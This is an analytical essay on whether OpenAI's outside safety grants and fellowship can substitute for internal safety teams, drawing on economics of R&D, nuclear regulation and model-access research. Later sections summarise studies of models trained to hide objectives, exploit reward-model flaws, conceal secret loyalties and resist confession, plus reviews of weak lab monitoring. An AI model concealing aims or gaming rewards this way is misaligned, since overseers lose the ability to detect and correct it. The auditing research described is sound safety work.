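A more serious gap is that neither figure measures safety spending. A $7.5 million grant is the same share of OpenAI's revenue whether the company spends $2 billion or $20 million a year on internal safety work, but it would be a small addition in the first case and a large part of the total safety effort in the second.

The fellowship costs little as well. OpenAI's public announcement gives no amounts, but crypto.news' *OpenAI Is Paying Researchers to Find What Could Go Wrong* reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. A cryptocurrency news site is not an ideal source, but the figures are plausible because they match what Anthropic pays its fellows, and Constellation gives empirical researchers in its own fellowship about the same amount for computing. At these rates each OpenAI fellow costs about $150,000 over 21 weeks, so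 fifty fellows would cost about as much as the Alignment Project grant.

OpenAI's own staff have much more to work with than the fellows do. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to about $50,000 over a month of 21 working days, more than three times a fellow's monthly computing money.

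List prices overstate the cost to OpenAI, which pays only to run the models. They also overstate the cost of a fellow's API credits, so the programme may be even cheaper than it looks. The $2,400 covers only the use of AI models, and any chips that OpenAI's staff use to train models would probably be extra. Fellows may need part of their $15,000 to rent chips for experiments, which makes the real gap wider. The comparison is with OpenAI's researchers in general, and the median one may well not work on safety, but Superalignment's experience suggests that a safety team inside OpenAI can also have much less than the company's average.

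The fellowship is generous by the standards of the field. MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, gave fellows in its autumn 2026 programme $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. The calculation also omits mentors' time, which may be the scarcest thing OpenAI provides. Safety researchers who mentor fellows have less time to work on the company's own models, and a lab that wanted only good publicity could have given money without offering mentors.

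The unkept pledge was much larger than any of these sums. If 20% of OpenAI's computing power was worth $1 billion over four years, then 1% to 2% was worth $50 million to $100 million, or very roughly $10 million to $20 million over the team's ten months. So even the under-resourced internal team probably used computing power worth at least as much as all the Fast Grants combined, and OpenAI was also paying about 25 salaries. To make up for losing a team like that, outside grants would have had to be several times larger, even if outsiders could have done the same work.

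### Replies to the critics

The timing of the fellowship is the weakest part of the critics' case. The Next Web reported that OpenAI announced it at 12:12 p.m. on the day the New Yorker article appeared, and Farrow pointed out the timing himself. But OpenAI can't have put the programme together that morning, because it had already settled the dates, the application form and the workspace in Berkeley. It could have picked the day, and it knew an article was coming, since the New Yorker printed OpenAI's denials alongside some of the claims. But the article was mainly about whether people could trust Altman, as Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) makes clear, and a fellowship would have been an odd reply to that. OpenAI had also been paying outside researchers since 2023.

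If the aim was good publicity, reputational substitution seems to have worked on some of the press and backfired with the rest. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) began by describing OpenAI favorably, as "expanding safety efforts beyond its walls", while The Next Web and crypto.news both led with the closed teams.

The crypto.news headline is wrong that OpenAI's internal safety teams "are already gone". OpenAI still tests its models before release and employs people to work on alignment. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists several of them as mentors for outside researchers, including Gabe Wu, an alignment researcher, and Dylan Sam, who works on safer training data and on monitoring models for harmful behaviour.

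A company can also close a safety team without losing its work. OpenAI said that it had moved the Superalignment researchers into its wider research group, and several AI safety experts told The Information that keeping them separate might have been the mistake, partly because separation can set safety staff against everyone else. This view has some merit, because a researcher who works alongside the people training the next model can affect how they train it, while a separate team may write papers that those people never read.

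However, the reorganisation kept the staff but removed other parts of the team's capacity. Superalignment had a public mission, a leader who at first could argue with the chief executive, and a claim on the computing budget, even if OpenAI didn't honour it. Twenty-five people spread across a research department have none of these as a group. OpenAI also lost some expertise. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers, from different teams, who had left in recent months. There is no public information on how much safety work the reassigned staff went on to do.

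OpenAI's stronger reply is that it invests heavily in internal safety work. But its 20% pledge proved worthless, so a sceptic has good reason to want more than the company's word. Some of its later actions are better evidence. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model because of the model's results in alignment tests. A careless lab would lose far more from a delay like that than from a grant. The next month OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who disagree with the company about why.

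The charge that some work has moved outside is harder to answer. When Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation in May 2024, they emphasized testing models under development much more than theory about how to make future ones safe. Less than two years later, OpenAI was paying outsiders to do theory and arguing that labs have no comparative advantage in it. The argument may be right, but it suits a company that had already closed the team most closely associated with the long-term problem. It is fair to say that outside work has replaced some of OpenAI's internal work on theory, but not all of it, because Wu's listed interests at OpenAI include theoretical alignment.

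The sequence of events gives much less support to the idea that the grants took money from the internal team. Superalignment's researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better chips for work that made money, which OpenAI denies. If the team did lose resources, they went to products, since nobody has suggested that outsiders got the chips. The Fast Grants were about 1% of the value of the pledge, so cancelling them would have done almost nothing for the team.

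OpenAI's $7.5 million grant is a poor signal of its commitment to safety, but the money may still be well spent. It is enough for about 12 of the Alignment Project's grants at the average size, and some of the recipients have already produced useful work. A year of a mathematician's work costs the same whether the donor earned the money in two hours or in ten years.

The critics are therefore mostly right that the grants deserve little credit, but wrong that the money is wasted. If OpenAI offers a university group $500,000 for alignment theory, the group has no reason to refuse just because the company can easily afford it. But a legislator judging whether OpenAI takes safety seriously should give that grant almost no weight, and instead ask what share of the company's chips its safety researchers received last quarter. In 2024, at least, OpenAI set its computing budget quarterly, so it had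 the numbers to answer that question.

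## The case that outside research needs a strong internal team

Even someone who cares only about what the grants achieve has reason to want safety researchers inside the lab. If a university group proves that a training method is unsafe, somebody at the lab has to notice the proof, see that it applies to the next model and persuade colleagues to change the training. On this view, outside and inside work are complements, so a lab that weakens its own team also gets less from the outside researchers it pays.

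### Absorptive capacity

The argument comes from research on ordinary companies. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) used the title phrase to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know, and that firms often build it as a by-product of doing their own research. A research department therefore also makes the firm better at using other people's results.

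Cohen and Levinthal started from how individuals learn. Students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students for whom it was their first programming language, partly because they better understood the programming concepts. A company must also get the knowledge to the people who can use it. One specialist can follow the outside literature and translate it for everyone else, but Cohen and Levinthal warned that this may fail if colleagues lack the background to understand the translation. When a field is changing fast and nobody knows which part of the company could use a finding, they thought it better to expose many people to outside work than to rely on one.

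Lechner and colleagues proved that a judge's wrong verdicts can greatly multiply the mistakes debating AI models make while learning. To use this result, a lab would need someone who could follow the mathematics to talk with someone who knew how often the judges in its own training were wrong. A grant to the theorists pays for none of this. Cohen and Levinthal also argued that a firm's own research matters more when outside knowledge is not aimed at the firm's particular needs. Theory, which OpenAI wants outsiders to do, is about as far from a lab's immediate needs as safety research gets. A finished test that any engineer can run takes much less expertise to absorb.

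Cohen and Levinthal doubted that firms could do well by hiring expertise only when they need it. Much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, including its routines, its products and who knows what, and people learn it only by working there. They cited evidence that new technical staff take considerable time to fit in. They also quoted a 1977 defence of AT&T's decision to keep Bell Labs in-house, on the grounds that its researchers had to understand both the state of the art and the telephone system's problems.

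A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may not see why later discoveries matter, and so may see no reason to start again, while catching up gets more expensive. Cohen and Levinthal called this "lockout". For example, a lab that closed its theory group because theory looked unpromising would struggle to notice when theory began to work.

### A test for complements

Economists have an exact test for whether two activities are complements. Let P be how well the lab does, with a first number that is 1 if the lab has an internal team and 0 if it doesn't, and a second number that is 1 if outsiders are also working on the problem and 0 if they aren't. The two are complements if

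P(1,1) − P(0,1) ≥ P(1,0) − P(0,0).

The left side is what the internal team adds when outsiders are at work, and the right side is what it adds when they aren't. Here are two invented cases, where P is the number of serious flaws a lab fixes in a year:

| | Neither | Team only | Outsiders only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff fix what outsiders find | 0 | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Staff and outsiders find the same flaws | 0 | 10 | 8 | 12 |

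When staff fix what outsiders find, the team adds 16 fixes with outsiders present and 10 without them, so the case holds. The outsiders add eight fixes if there is a team but only two if there isn't, because most of the flaws they report then go unfixed. When both groups find the same flaws, the team adds only four fixes to the outsiders' work, compared with 10 on its own, so the case fails. The lab still gets the most fixes with both groups, but it could close its team and keep two-thirds of them.

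The argument that outside work can't replace an internal team because the two are complements is missing a step. Suppose a team alone produces 10 fixes, outsiders alone produce 10, and both together produce 25. The two are complements, because outsiders add 15 fixes when there is a team and only 10 when there isn't, yet a lab with only outsiders does as well as a lab with only a team. Showing that grants can't make up for a missing team also requires evidence that outsiders achieve little on their own, which means looking at organisations that bought outside work and did little safety work themselves.

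### Evidence from other industries

*In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy* (Cassiman and Veugelers, 2006) reports this test on Belgian manufacturers and concludes that internal research and outside knowledge are complements. A 2003 draft by Cassiman and Veugelers gives the details. They had complete data from a 1993 survey on 269 firms that were trying to introduce new products or processes. Some firms did their own research, and some bought knowledge by licensing technology, paying for research or advice, taking over other companies or hiring away skilled staff. Cassiman and Veugelers measured success by the share of 1992 sales that came from products the firm had introduced or substantially improved since 1990.

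Firms that did both got 20.5% of their sales from such products, about seven percentage points more than the others. The test still supported complementarity after Cassiman and Veugelers controlled for size, exports, innovation spending and industry. If the activities were not complements, a result that strong would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time, or 8% after a correction for the survey's lack of data on firms that didn't innovate.

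Only 6% of the firms, or about 16, bought knowledge without doing any research themselves, so the sample of firms that most resemble a lab with grants and no team is small. Cassiman and Veugelers also say that their data can't prove that doing research and buying knowledge complement each other, since a well-run firm might do both and sell more new products simply because it is well run.

The Belgian study sorted firms by whether they did any research, so it can't show how much is enough. *Is there complementarity or substitutability between internal and external R&D strategies?* (Hagedoorn and Wang, 2012) covered 83 established drug companies between 1986 and 2000, when biotechnology was changing how the industry found drugs. The study counted each company's biotechnology patents and recorded whether it had formed research alliances with biotech start-ups or bought any for their research.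 Internal and outside research were complements at companies that spent heavily on their own research, and substitutes at companies that spent little.

The 2010 working paper by Hagedoorn and Wang found that internal and outside research were substitutes at companies with annual research spending of up to 886, probably in millions of inflation-adjusted dollars. They were complements from about 1,364 to 2,689, with no clear relationship in between. Nobody can convert these figures into a number of safety researchers, but the pattern is what absorptive capacity predicts. Hagedoorn and Wang suggest that companies with little research of their own were bad at choosing and using outside work. They also suggest that weak companies relied too heavily on their partners, which is a different explanation because it means the partners were doing at least some of the company's job.

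The result is also slightly weaker evidence against small teams than it seems, because Hagedoorn and Wang measured effects in percentages. Extra internal spending might raise patents from 10 to 11.1 at a company without outside partners and from 20 to 22 at a company with them. Their method would count internal and outside research as substitutes, because the 10% gain with partners is smaller than the 11% gain without them. Under the inequality above they would be complements, because two extra patents are more than 1.1.

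The companies in both studies chose their outside knowledge and paid for it. A lab that funds a pooled grant programme gets whatever the researchers discover, which is closer to how companies receive university science. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied this for American listed companies from 1980 to 2015 in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*. A scientific breakthrough can increase university and company research at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether one affects the other. They therefore used changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the party politics of the congressional subcommittees that set them, because those politics have little to do with which science is promising.

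The effect depended on the form the science took. When the supply of university patents relevant to a company rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much the supply typically varies), the company's own patents fell by about 51% and its scientific papers by about 33%. A one-standard-deviation rise in relevant PhD dissertations, a proxy for newly trained scientists, increased the company's patents by about 53% and its papers by about 22%. University papers by themselves had little effect.

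The later version, *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*, adds that the response to papers varied a good deal and that complementarity was stronger in the life sciences and among firms near the technological frontier. The 2023 paper had already found that frontier firms gained more from new scientists and cut back less in response to university patents.

In AI safety, a finished tool such as SecureBio's virology test is roughly equivalent to a university patent, because a lab can use it instead of building its own. A proof about debate is like a university paper and does little for a company that can't develop it further. But the 51% figure surely overstates how much company research a safety tool would displace. Arora and colleagues think university inventions may reduce company research because start-ups use them to compete with established firms, and a freely published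 safety test doesn't take customers from a lab.

Patents and sales are poor proxies for safety. A drug company that ignores a good outside idea loses money, so it has good reason to use what it can, but a lab can know that its new model is dangerous and still want to release it. Patent counts also treat each invention as a gain, while in safety one neglected warning can matter more than a hundred adopted ideas. These studies are decent evidence that companies with their own researchers are better at using outside research, but they can't show that a lab would act on a finding that cost it money. Industries in which mistakes kill people are a closer comparison for that question.

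### The intelligent customer

British nuclear operators can buy safety work from contractors, as long as they keep enough expertise to know what they are buying. The Office for Nuclear Regulation explains the rule to its inspectors in *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024). An operator must be an "intelligent customer" for any purchased work that could affect nuclear safety. It needs people who understand when work is necessary and who can specify it, set the standards, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result.

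ONR gives the example of a contractor who prepares a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe. The operator's staff must make sure the contractor is qualified, follows an appropriate method and uses the correct data and assumptions. They must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it where necessary and be able to lead in presenting the safety case to the regulator. However, they don't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves.

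Applied to AI, this is a lower standard than many critics of outside funding would set. A lab could pay an outside group to run all of its biology tests, as long as it kept some biologists who could explain why those were the right tests and judge what a bad score meant. ONR sets no minimum number of staff, but it expects operators to justify the size of their core safety team and to have contingency plans where only one person can do a job.

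The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) prefers that an operator's core team be direct employees. It also accepts "embedded contractors", provided the operator trains them and they work to its rules much as employees do. ONR counts even the company that designed the reactor as outside help, however well it knows the plant. Embedded assessors from METR or Apollo Research would not qualify as embedded contractors, even with a desk at the lab and an employee's access, because they work for their own organisations. Their independence helps them check the lab's judgement, but it also means they can't make those judgements for the lab.

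The rule fits evaluation contracts better than research grants. Inspectors may ask an operator how it decided that it needed outside expertise, how it wrote the specification and why it chose the contractor. OpenAI could answer such questions about a test it had commissioned, but not about an economist's project that the UK AI Security Institute selected. For a grant, it is more useful to ask afterwards who at the lab read the results and what they decided to do.

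ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents in hazardous industries, including the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, is the most thorough account of how an organisation, in this case the British military, stopped being an intelligent customer. It investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died.

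BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. In a later speech, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that outsourcing it had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". According to the review's executive summary, the ministry's project team failed to act as an intelligent customer at any stage. It left a relatively junior person to manage the work without adequate supervision, and it didn't read BAE's reports carefully.

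The review's thirteenth chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, describes how the ministry got into this state. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut the cost of its output by 20% in about five years. Over the following years the ministry abolished the post of RAF chief engineer, let its engineering skills decline and gave industry more of the work that uniformed staff had done. A team that inspected the Nimrod fleet in 1998 had already warned about low staffing and declining experience, but its concerns were dismissed as uninformed crew-room comment. Haddon-Cave concluded that the organisational failings were a significant cause of the accident.

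This is strong evidence that buying safety work is dangerous when nobody competent reads it. The Nimrod project team existed throughout, with the formal responsibility and some of the staff, but it was busy with cuts, reorganisation and two wars, so counting safety employees would not have revealed the problem. Haddon-Cave also blamed BAE and QinetiQ, and a more careful contractor might have found the danger without the customer's help.

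In another major report on British defence buying, Bernard Gray drew nearly the opposite lesson. According to RUSI's *Two major reports on UK defence acquisition, two contrasting visions of reform*, he thought only the private sector could provide the talent for much of the work. A ministry that can't match industry's salaries may struggle to be an intelligent customer. AI labs can't use that excuse, because they can usually pay more than the universities and nonprofits they fund.

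### How OpenAI followed up an outside discovery

The clearest case in AI safety of a lab building on an outside result began in February 2025 with *Emergent Misalignment*, by Jan Betley and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

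On a set of eight such questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. To find out whether the insecure code alone was responsible, Betley and colleagues trained one model on secure code and another on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Neither became broadly misaligned, so the apparent intention behind the code seemed to matter more than the code itself.

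Betley and colleagues could retrain GPT-4o through a service OpenAI sold to customers, but they couldn't examine its internals, and they left open why the effect occurred. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI took up that question in a June 2025 paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They first showed that the effect wasn't limited to training on insecure code. Training on bad advice about health or other subjects also caused it, as did reinforcement learning (training by reward) that rewarded a reasoning model for wrong answers.

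They then used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the bad training. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. Some features had become much more active. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responded to things like quotations from morally dubious characters. The original model began to give misaligned answers when the researchers strengthened this feature, and the misaligned models gave fewer bad answers when they weakened it.

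The work also produced two results a lab could use. When the model that had learned from insecure code was then trained on just 120 examples of secure code, its rate of misaligned answers fell to zero. And in some experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model's answers still looked fine. A lab that watched the feature during training might catch the problem before it showed up in ordinary tests.

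OpenAI could do this quickly because it had already built the tool. In June 2024 its researchers published a method for training very large sparse autoencoders on GPT-4. Its authors included Superalignment's former leaders, Sutskever and Leike, and Tom Dupré la Tour, who later co-wrote the paper on emergent misalignment. Part of the capacity OpenAI used in 2025 therefore came from internal research it did before closing Superalignment. The follow-up appeared 13 months after the closure, so OpenAI could still do research in this field, even if it lost capacity in others.

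Other researchers made considerable progress without an internal team, so the episode doesn't prove that outsiders need one. In the same month as OpenAI's paper, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues traced emergent misalignment inside an open-weight model from Alibaba. They found a single direction in the model's internal activity that they could remove to suppress most of the bad behaviour, and the same direction worked on versions of the model trained on different bad data. Two of their co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so this wasn't purely outside work, but anyone could get the model they used.

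By this test, outsiders working alone achieved more than the third view suggests. They discovered the problem and explained a good part of it. OpenAI's staff explained it in the company's own models, including a reasoning model whose training outsiders could not have repeated. Only the staff could build an early warning system into the way OpenAI trains its products, but the 2025 paper proposed such a system without showing it at work on a model due for release.

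Because the discovery was public, Anthropic or Google DeepMind could also study it in their own models. A company with no internal safety team could in principle pay for research that makes its competitors' models safer but doesn't help its own customers.

### Fellows who become staff

Outside funding can also build the internal team directly. About 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's fellowship, and 35% of those who finished joined its safety staff. If nearly all of them have finished, that is about 70 people, almost three times as many as OpenAI had on Superalignment when it closed the team. The fellowship costs roughly $125,000 a fellow, so Anthropic spends about $360,000 for each one it hires, not counting mentors' time. It also gets four months of research from each of the others.

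Arora and colleagues found that trained scientists increased company research, while papers had little effect. This suggests that trained researchers may be the most valuable thing a lab gets from its outside funding. A former fellow also avoids some of the delay that Cohen and Levinthal described, because they have already worked with the lab's staff and know what its teams need. Someone who arrives straight from a university has to learn that on the job.

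The 35% doesn't show how many of these people Anthropic would have hired anyway. Good candidates for a safety job are also good candidates for a fellowship, and a fast-growing company might have found many of them through ordinary recruitment. Each hire also leaves one fewer researcher available to work elsewhere, so the internal team gains partly at the expense of universities and nonprofits.

A grant to an economist at Yale is unlikely to lead to a job at OpenAI, so it does much less than a fellowship to build the internal team. But a fellowship works only if the lab already employs safety researchers with time to supervise. A lab that had closed its safety team could still fund outside grants, but it would have nobody to mentor fellows.

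## How much safety work depends on access to frontier models

Critics of outside funding say that grants can't replace a safety team because outsiders lack the team's access to the models. How far this is true depends on the work. A mathematician who studies AI debate needs no model, but someone who wants to know whether a lab's newest model has a hidden aim may need to see its internal workings and its training data.

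*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) reviews the kinds of access used in earlier studies and draws on interviews with AI researchers about what they needed. It reports that a lack of access to relevant models often limited research, but that needs differed greatly between research areas. It recommends a "research API" that would let outsiders study a lab's private models without getting a copy.

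### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box, grey-box and white-box access for safety testers. The distinction is useful for other research too.

With black-box access, a researcher sends the model inputs and reads its outputs. A lab can make this more useful by also sharing the chain of thought, early checkpoints and a "helpful-only" version, which was not trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a tester asks the public model how to make a nerve agent and it refuses, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not whether the model knows the answer. Testing the helpful-only version can show whether it does. Black-box testing can still miss rare failures because nobody can try every input. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a tester who tries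 10,000 prompts at random has about a 1% chance of seeing it.

Grey-box access gives researchers a partial view of the model's internals and some power to change it. They may be able to see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or retrain the model on their own data. If a model begins its reply to a dangerous request with "Sure" once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who can only collect replies needs about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A tester who can see the probabilities can find it with a single request. Retraining can reveal abilities that a safeguard has hidden but not removed.

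White-box access lets researchers read and alter all of a model's internal activity, and retrain the model towards any goal they can write down mathematically. They can then look for internal signs that the model is lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried this on a closed model, though they relied on public information.

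Testers also need information and time. They can plan better tests if they know which dangerous topics the training data covered and what the lab's own tests found. Testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or re-run the ones that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious problems. The outside testers of two 2025 Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had only about a week.

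| Access | What it lets a researcher find out | Who has it outside the labs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to a public model | How the model behaves with ordinary users; jailbreaks | Anyone |
| A version without safeguards | What the model could do for a criminal who got past them | Some evaluators |
| Retraining | Whether safeguards survive; what new training does to behaviour | Anyone, for open-weight models; customers, for some closed ones |
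| Internal activity | Possible signs of hidden aims or deliberate failure | Anyone, for open-weight models; very few people, for closed ones |
| Training data | Where a behaviour came from | Very few people, even for open-weight models |
| Unreleased models | Risks before release, or from use inside the lab | Selected evaluators and embedded assessors |

European rules now affect some of these rows. Labs that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code says this may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, but it doesn't define any of these. Charnock and colleagues interpret best practice as requiring at least black-box access before release, including access to chains of thought and the versions with the fewest safeguards. In their reading, the state of the art would add retraining and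 word probabilities, and white-box access would go further. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues think labs could already provide the middle level of access safely, but they admit that people can read the Code differently. The provisions cover only people who evaluate models for serious risks, so a professor with a grant to study how models learn to flatter people has no right under them to access a private model.

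Giving outside researchers wider access also takes up the time of a lab's staff, who have to set it up, supervise it and protect the company's secrets. A lab that closed its safety team to save money would find it harder to provide that access.

### The hidden-objective game

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is the best-known test of whether investigators can discover a model's hidden aim. Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then asked four teams who didn't know the aim to investigate.

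The aim was to get high grades from the reward model, a second AI that grades answers during training so that people don't have to grade them all. Real reward models have flaws, and a model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers. Marks and colleagues invented 52 such flaws, including one that gives recipes higher grades for containing chocolate, whether or not it belongs there.

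The researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents that described the flaws as if they were research findings. They then trained it to give answers that exploited most of the flaws, but left a few out of this training. Finally, they trained it to conceal this behavior when questioned. The model also exploited the flaws it had only read about, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores and not just a list of odd habits.

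Three of the four teams could inspect the model's internals and search its training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team, which could only send the model inputs through an API, did not. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that got the model to reveal things it had learned to hide.

This is weaker support for the critics than it looks, because it comes from one game with one model. Even if access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team with the least access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The teams may also have differed in skill. And Marks and colleagues had put the aim into the model partly by using documents that described it, so a team that searched the training data could find the answer written down. A model that picked up a bad aim by accident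 would probably not come with such documents.

People can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes having AI agents play it many times instead. An agent working alone under realistic conditions found the hidden aim in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the figure rose to 42%. The interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and the search of the training data were key to winning, which fits the result of the human game. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so they may do less well on an unfamiliar model.

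Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the auditing game model from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B so that anyone could study it. They tried two methods from the original study that don't require access to the model's internals. The first has the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the second has it continue a third-person passage about the assistant. The original model revealed a clue in 1.2% of samples with the first method and 11.4% with the second. At the higher rate, 20 samples would give about a 91% chance of at least one clue. Both methods failed almost completely on the rebuilt model.

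Sheshadri and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that activated when the rebuilt model exploited a flaw. The feature also responded to chemistry and to writing about machine learning, and they didn't run a new game, so they couldn't say whether the feature would have led a team to the answer.

The largest follow-up, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gives the critics less support. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

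With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. Its best tool raised this to 58% by using another AI to write many varied openings of texts for the model under investigation to continue, without looking at the model's internals. Tools that read or altered the internals helped less. On models that had learned their secret from documents and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, they made almost no difference. One tool meant to push the model towards honesty cut the investigator's overall success rate to 22.3%.

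*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result for models with planted biases in medical settings. Three ways of inspecting or altering the models' internals all helped an AI auditor find a bias about race, but one of them made the auditor worse at finding a bias about age.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often neglected a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or saw good evidence and drew no conclusion from it. An expert or a more capable AI might do better with the same tools, so access to a model's internals may still be useful. But the results show that even full access to a lab's model may not help an outside group that lacks the skill to use it.

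The results in *AuditBench* suggest an easy way for labs to help outside researchers. Its most successful tools need an API that lets a researcher write the start of the model's answer, or have the model continue plain text outside a conversation. Commercial chat products often don't allow this, but a lab could offer it to researchers without exposing the model's internals.

### What private documents reveal

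Sometimes outsiders learn more from a document than from a model. In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part of Anthropic's August report on the danger of its models acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers relied only on the company's internal version of the report and had none of the employee-like access that Anthropic announced for METR that month.

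Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was low, and the reviewers' best guess was that the company was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training mattered much less to their judgment. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

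The private version lowered the reviewers' opinion of Anthropic's monitoring, the systems that watch what its AI agents do inside the company. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), these include automated checks after the event and classifiers that can block an agent's action. The public version omitted some examples that led the reviewers to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

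Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The examples remain private, so other researchers can't check whether METR interpreted them correctly.

METR's next review, in November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time METR had extensive private data as well as the private report. The public report said that AI made the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put its central estimate just below two and said a higher figure was plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

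In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public wording was more reassuring than the evidence behind it, though not false.

Some risks depend so much on conditions inside a lab that a public model is little help in studying them. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran early in 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the dangers of the AI agents these companies use themselves. The danger from such an agent depends on which of the lab's computers it can reach and who checks its work, which nobody can learn through an API.

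### The argument for access parity

In mid-2026 some people in the AI safety field began to argue that outsiders also need frontier models as research assistants. They wanted "model access parity", meaning only a small gap between the models available to lab employees and those available to outside safety groups. If AI does a growing share of research, an outside group with a large budget but an older model may fall far behind a lab's own team.

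The advocates think the gap will come mostly from models that labs never release and from the months when labs use new models internally before releasing them. They worry less about price, usage limits, lab staff's ability to fine-tune models for their own work, or safeguards that refuse legitimate research requests. That summer, however, some outside researchers complained that the safeguards on Anthropic's public models had blocked parts of their work, while others doing similar research had no trouble.

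The advocates' estimates of the insiders' advantage come from the AI Futures model, a forecast of how quickly AI will automate AI research. It estimates how many times faster software research goes with AI's help:

| Date in the forecast | Lab staff | Outsiders with models 3 months older | Outsiders with models 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 | 2 | 1.5 |
| February 2029 | 84 | 9 | 3.3 |
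| May 2029 | 1,700 | 84 | 9 |

The advocates estimate that in June 2028 lab staff would work 1.4 times as fast as outsiders who were three months behind, but they mark their two outsider figures for that month as guesses. By May 2029, lab staff would work about 20 times as fast as those outsiders and almost 190 times as fast as outsiders who were six months behind. Elsewhere the advocates give a range of 2 to 60 times for the months when outside work matters most.

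These numbers depend almost entirely on how fast AI improves. If *u*(*t*) is the speed-up from the best model at time *t*, and outsiders are *L* months behind, the insiders' advantage is

*u*(*t*) / *u*(*t* − *L*).

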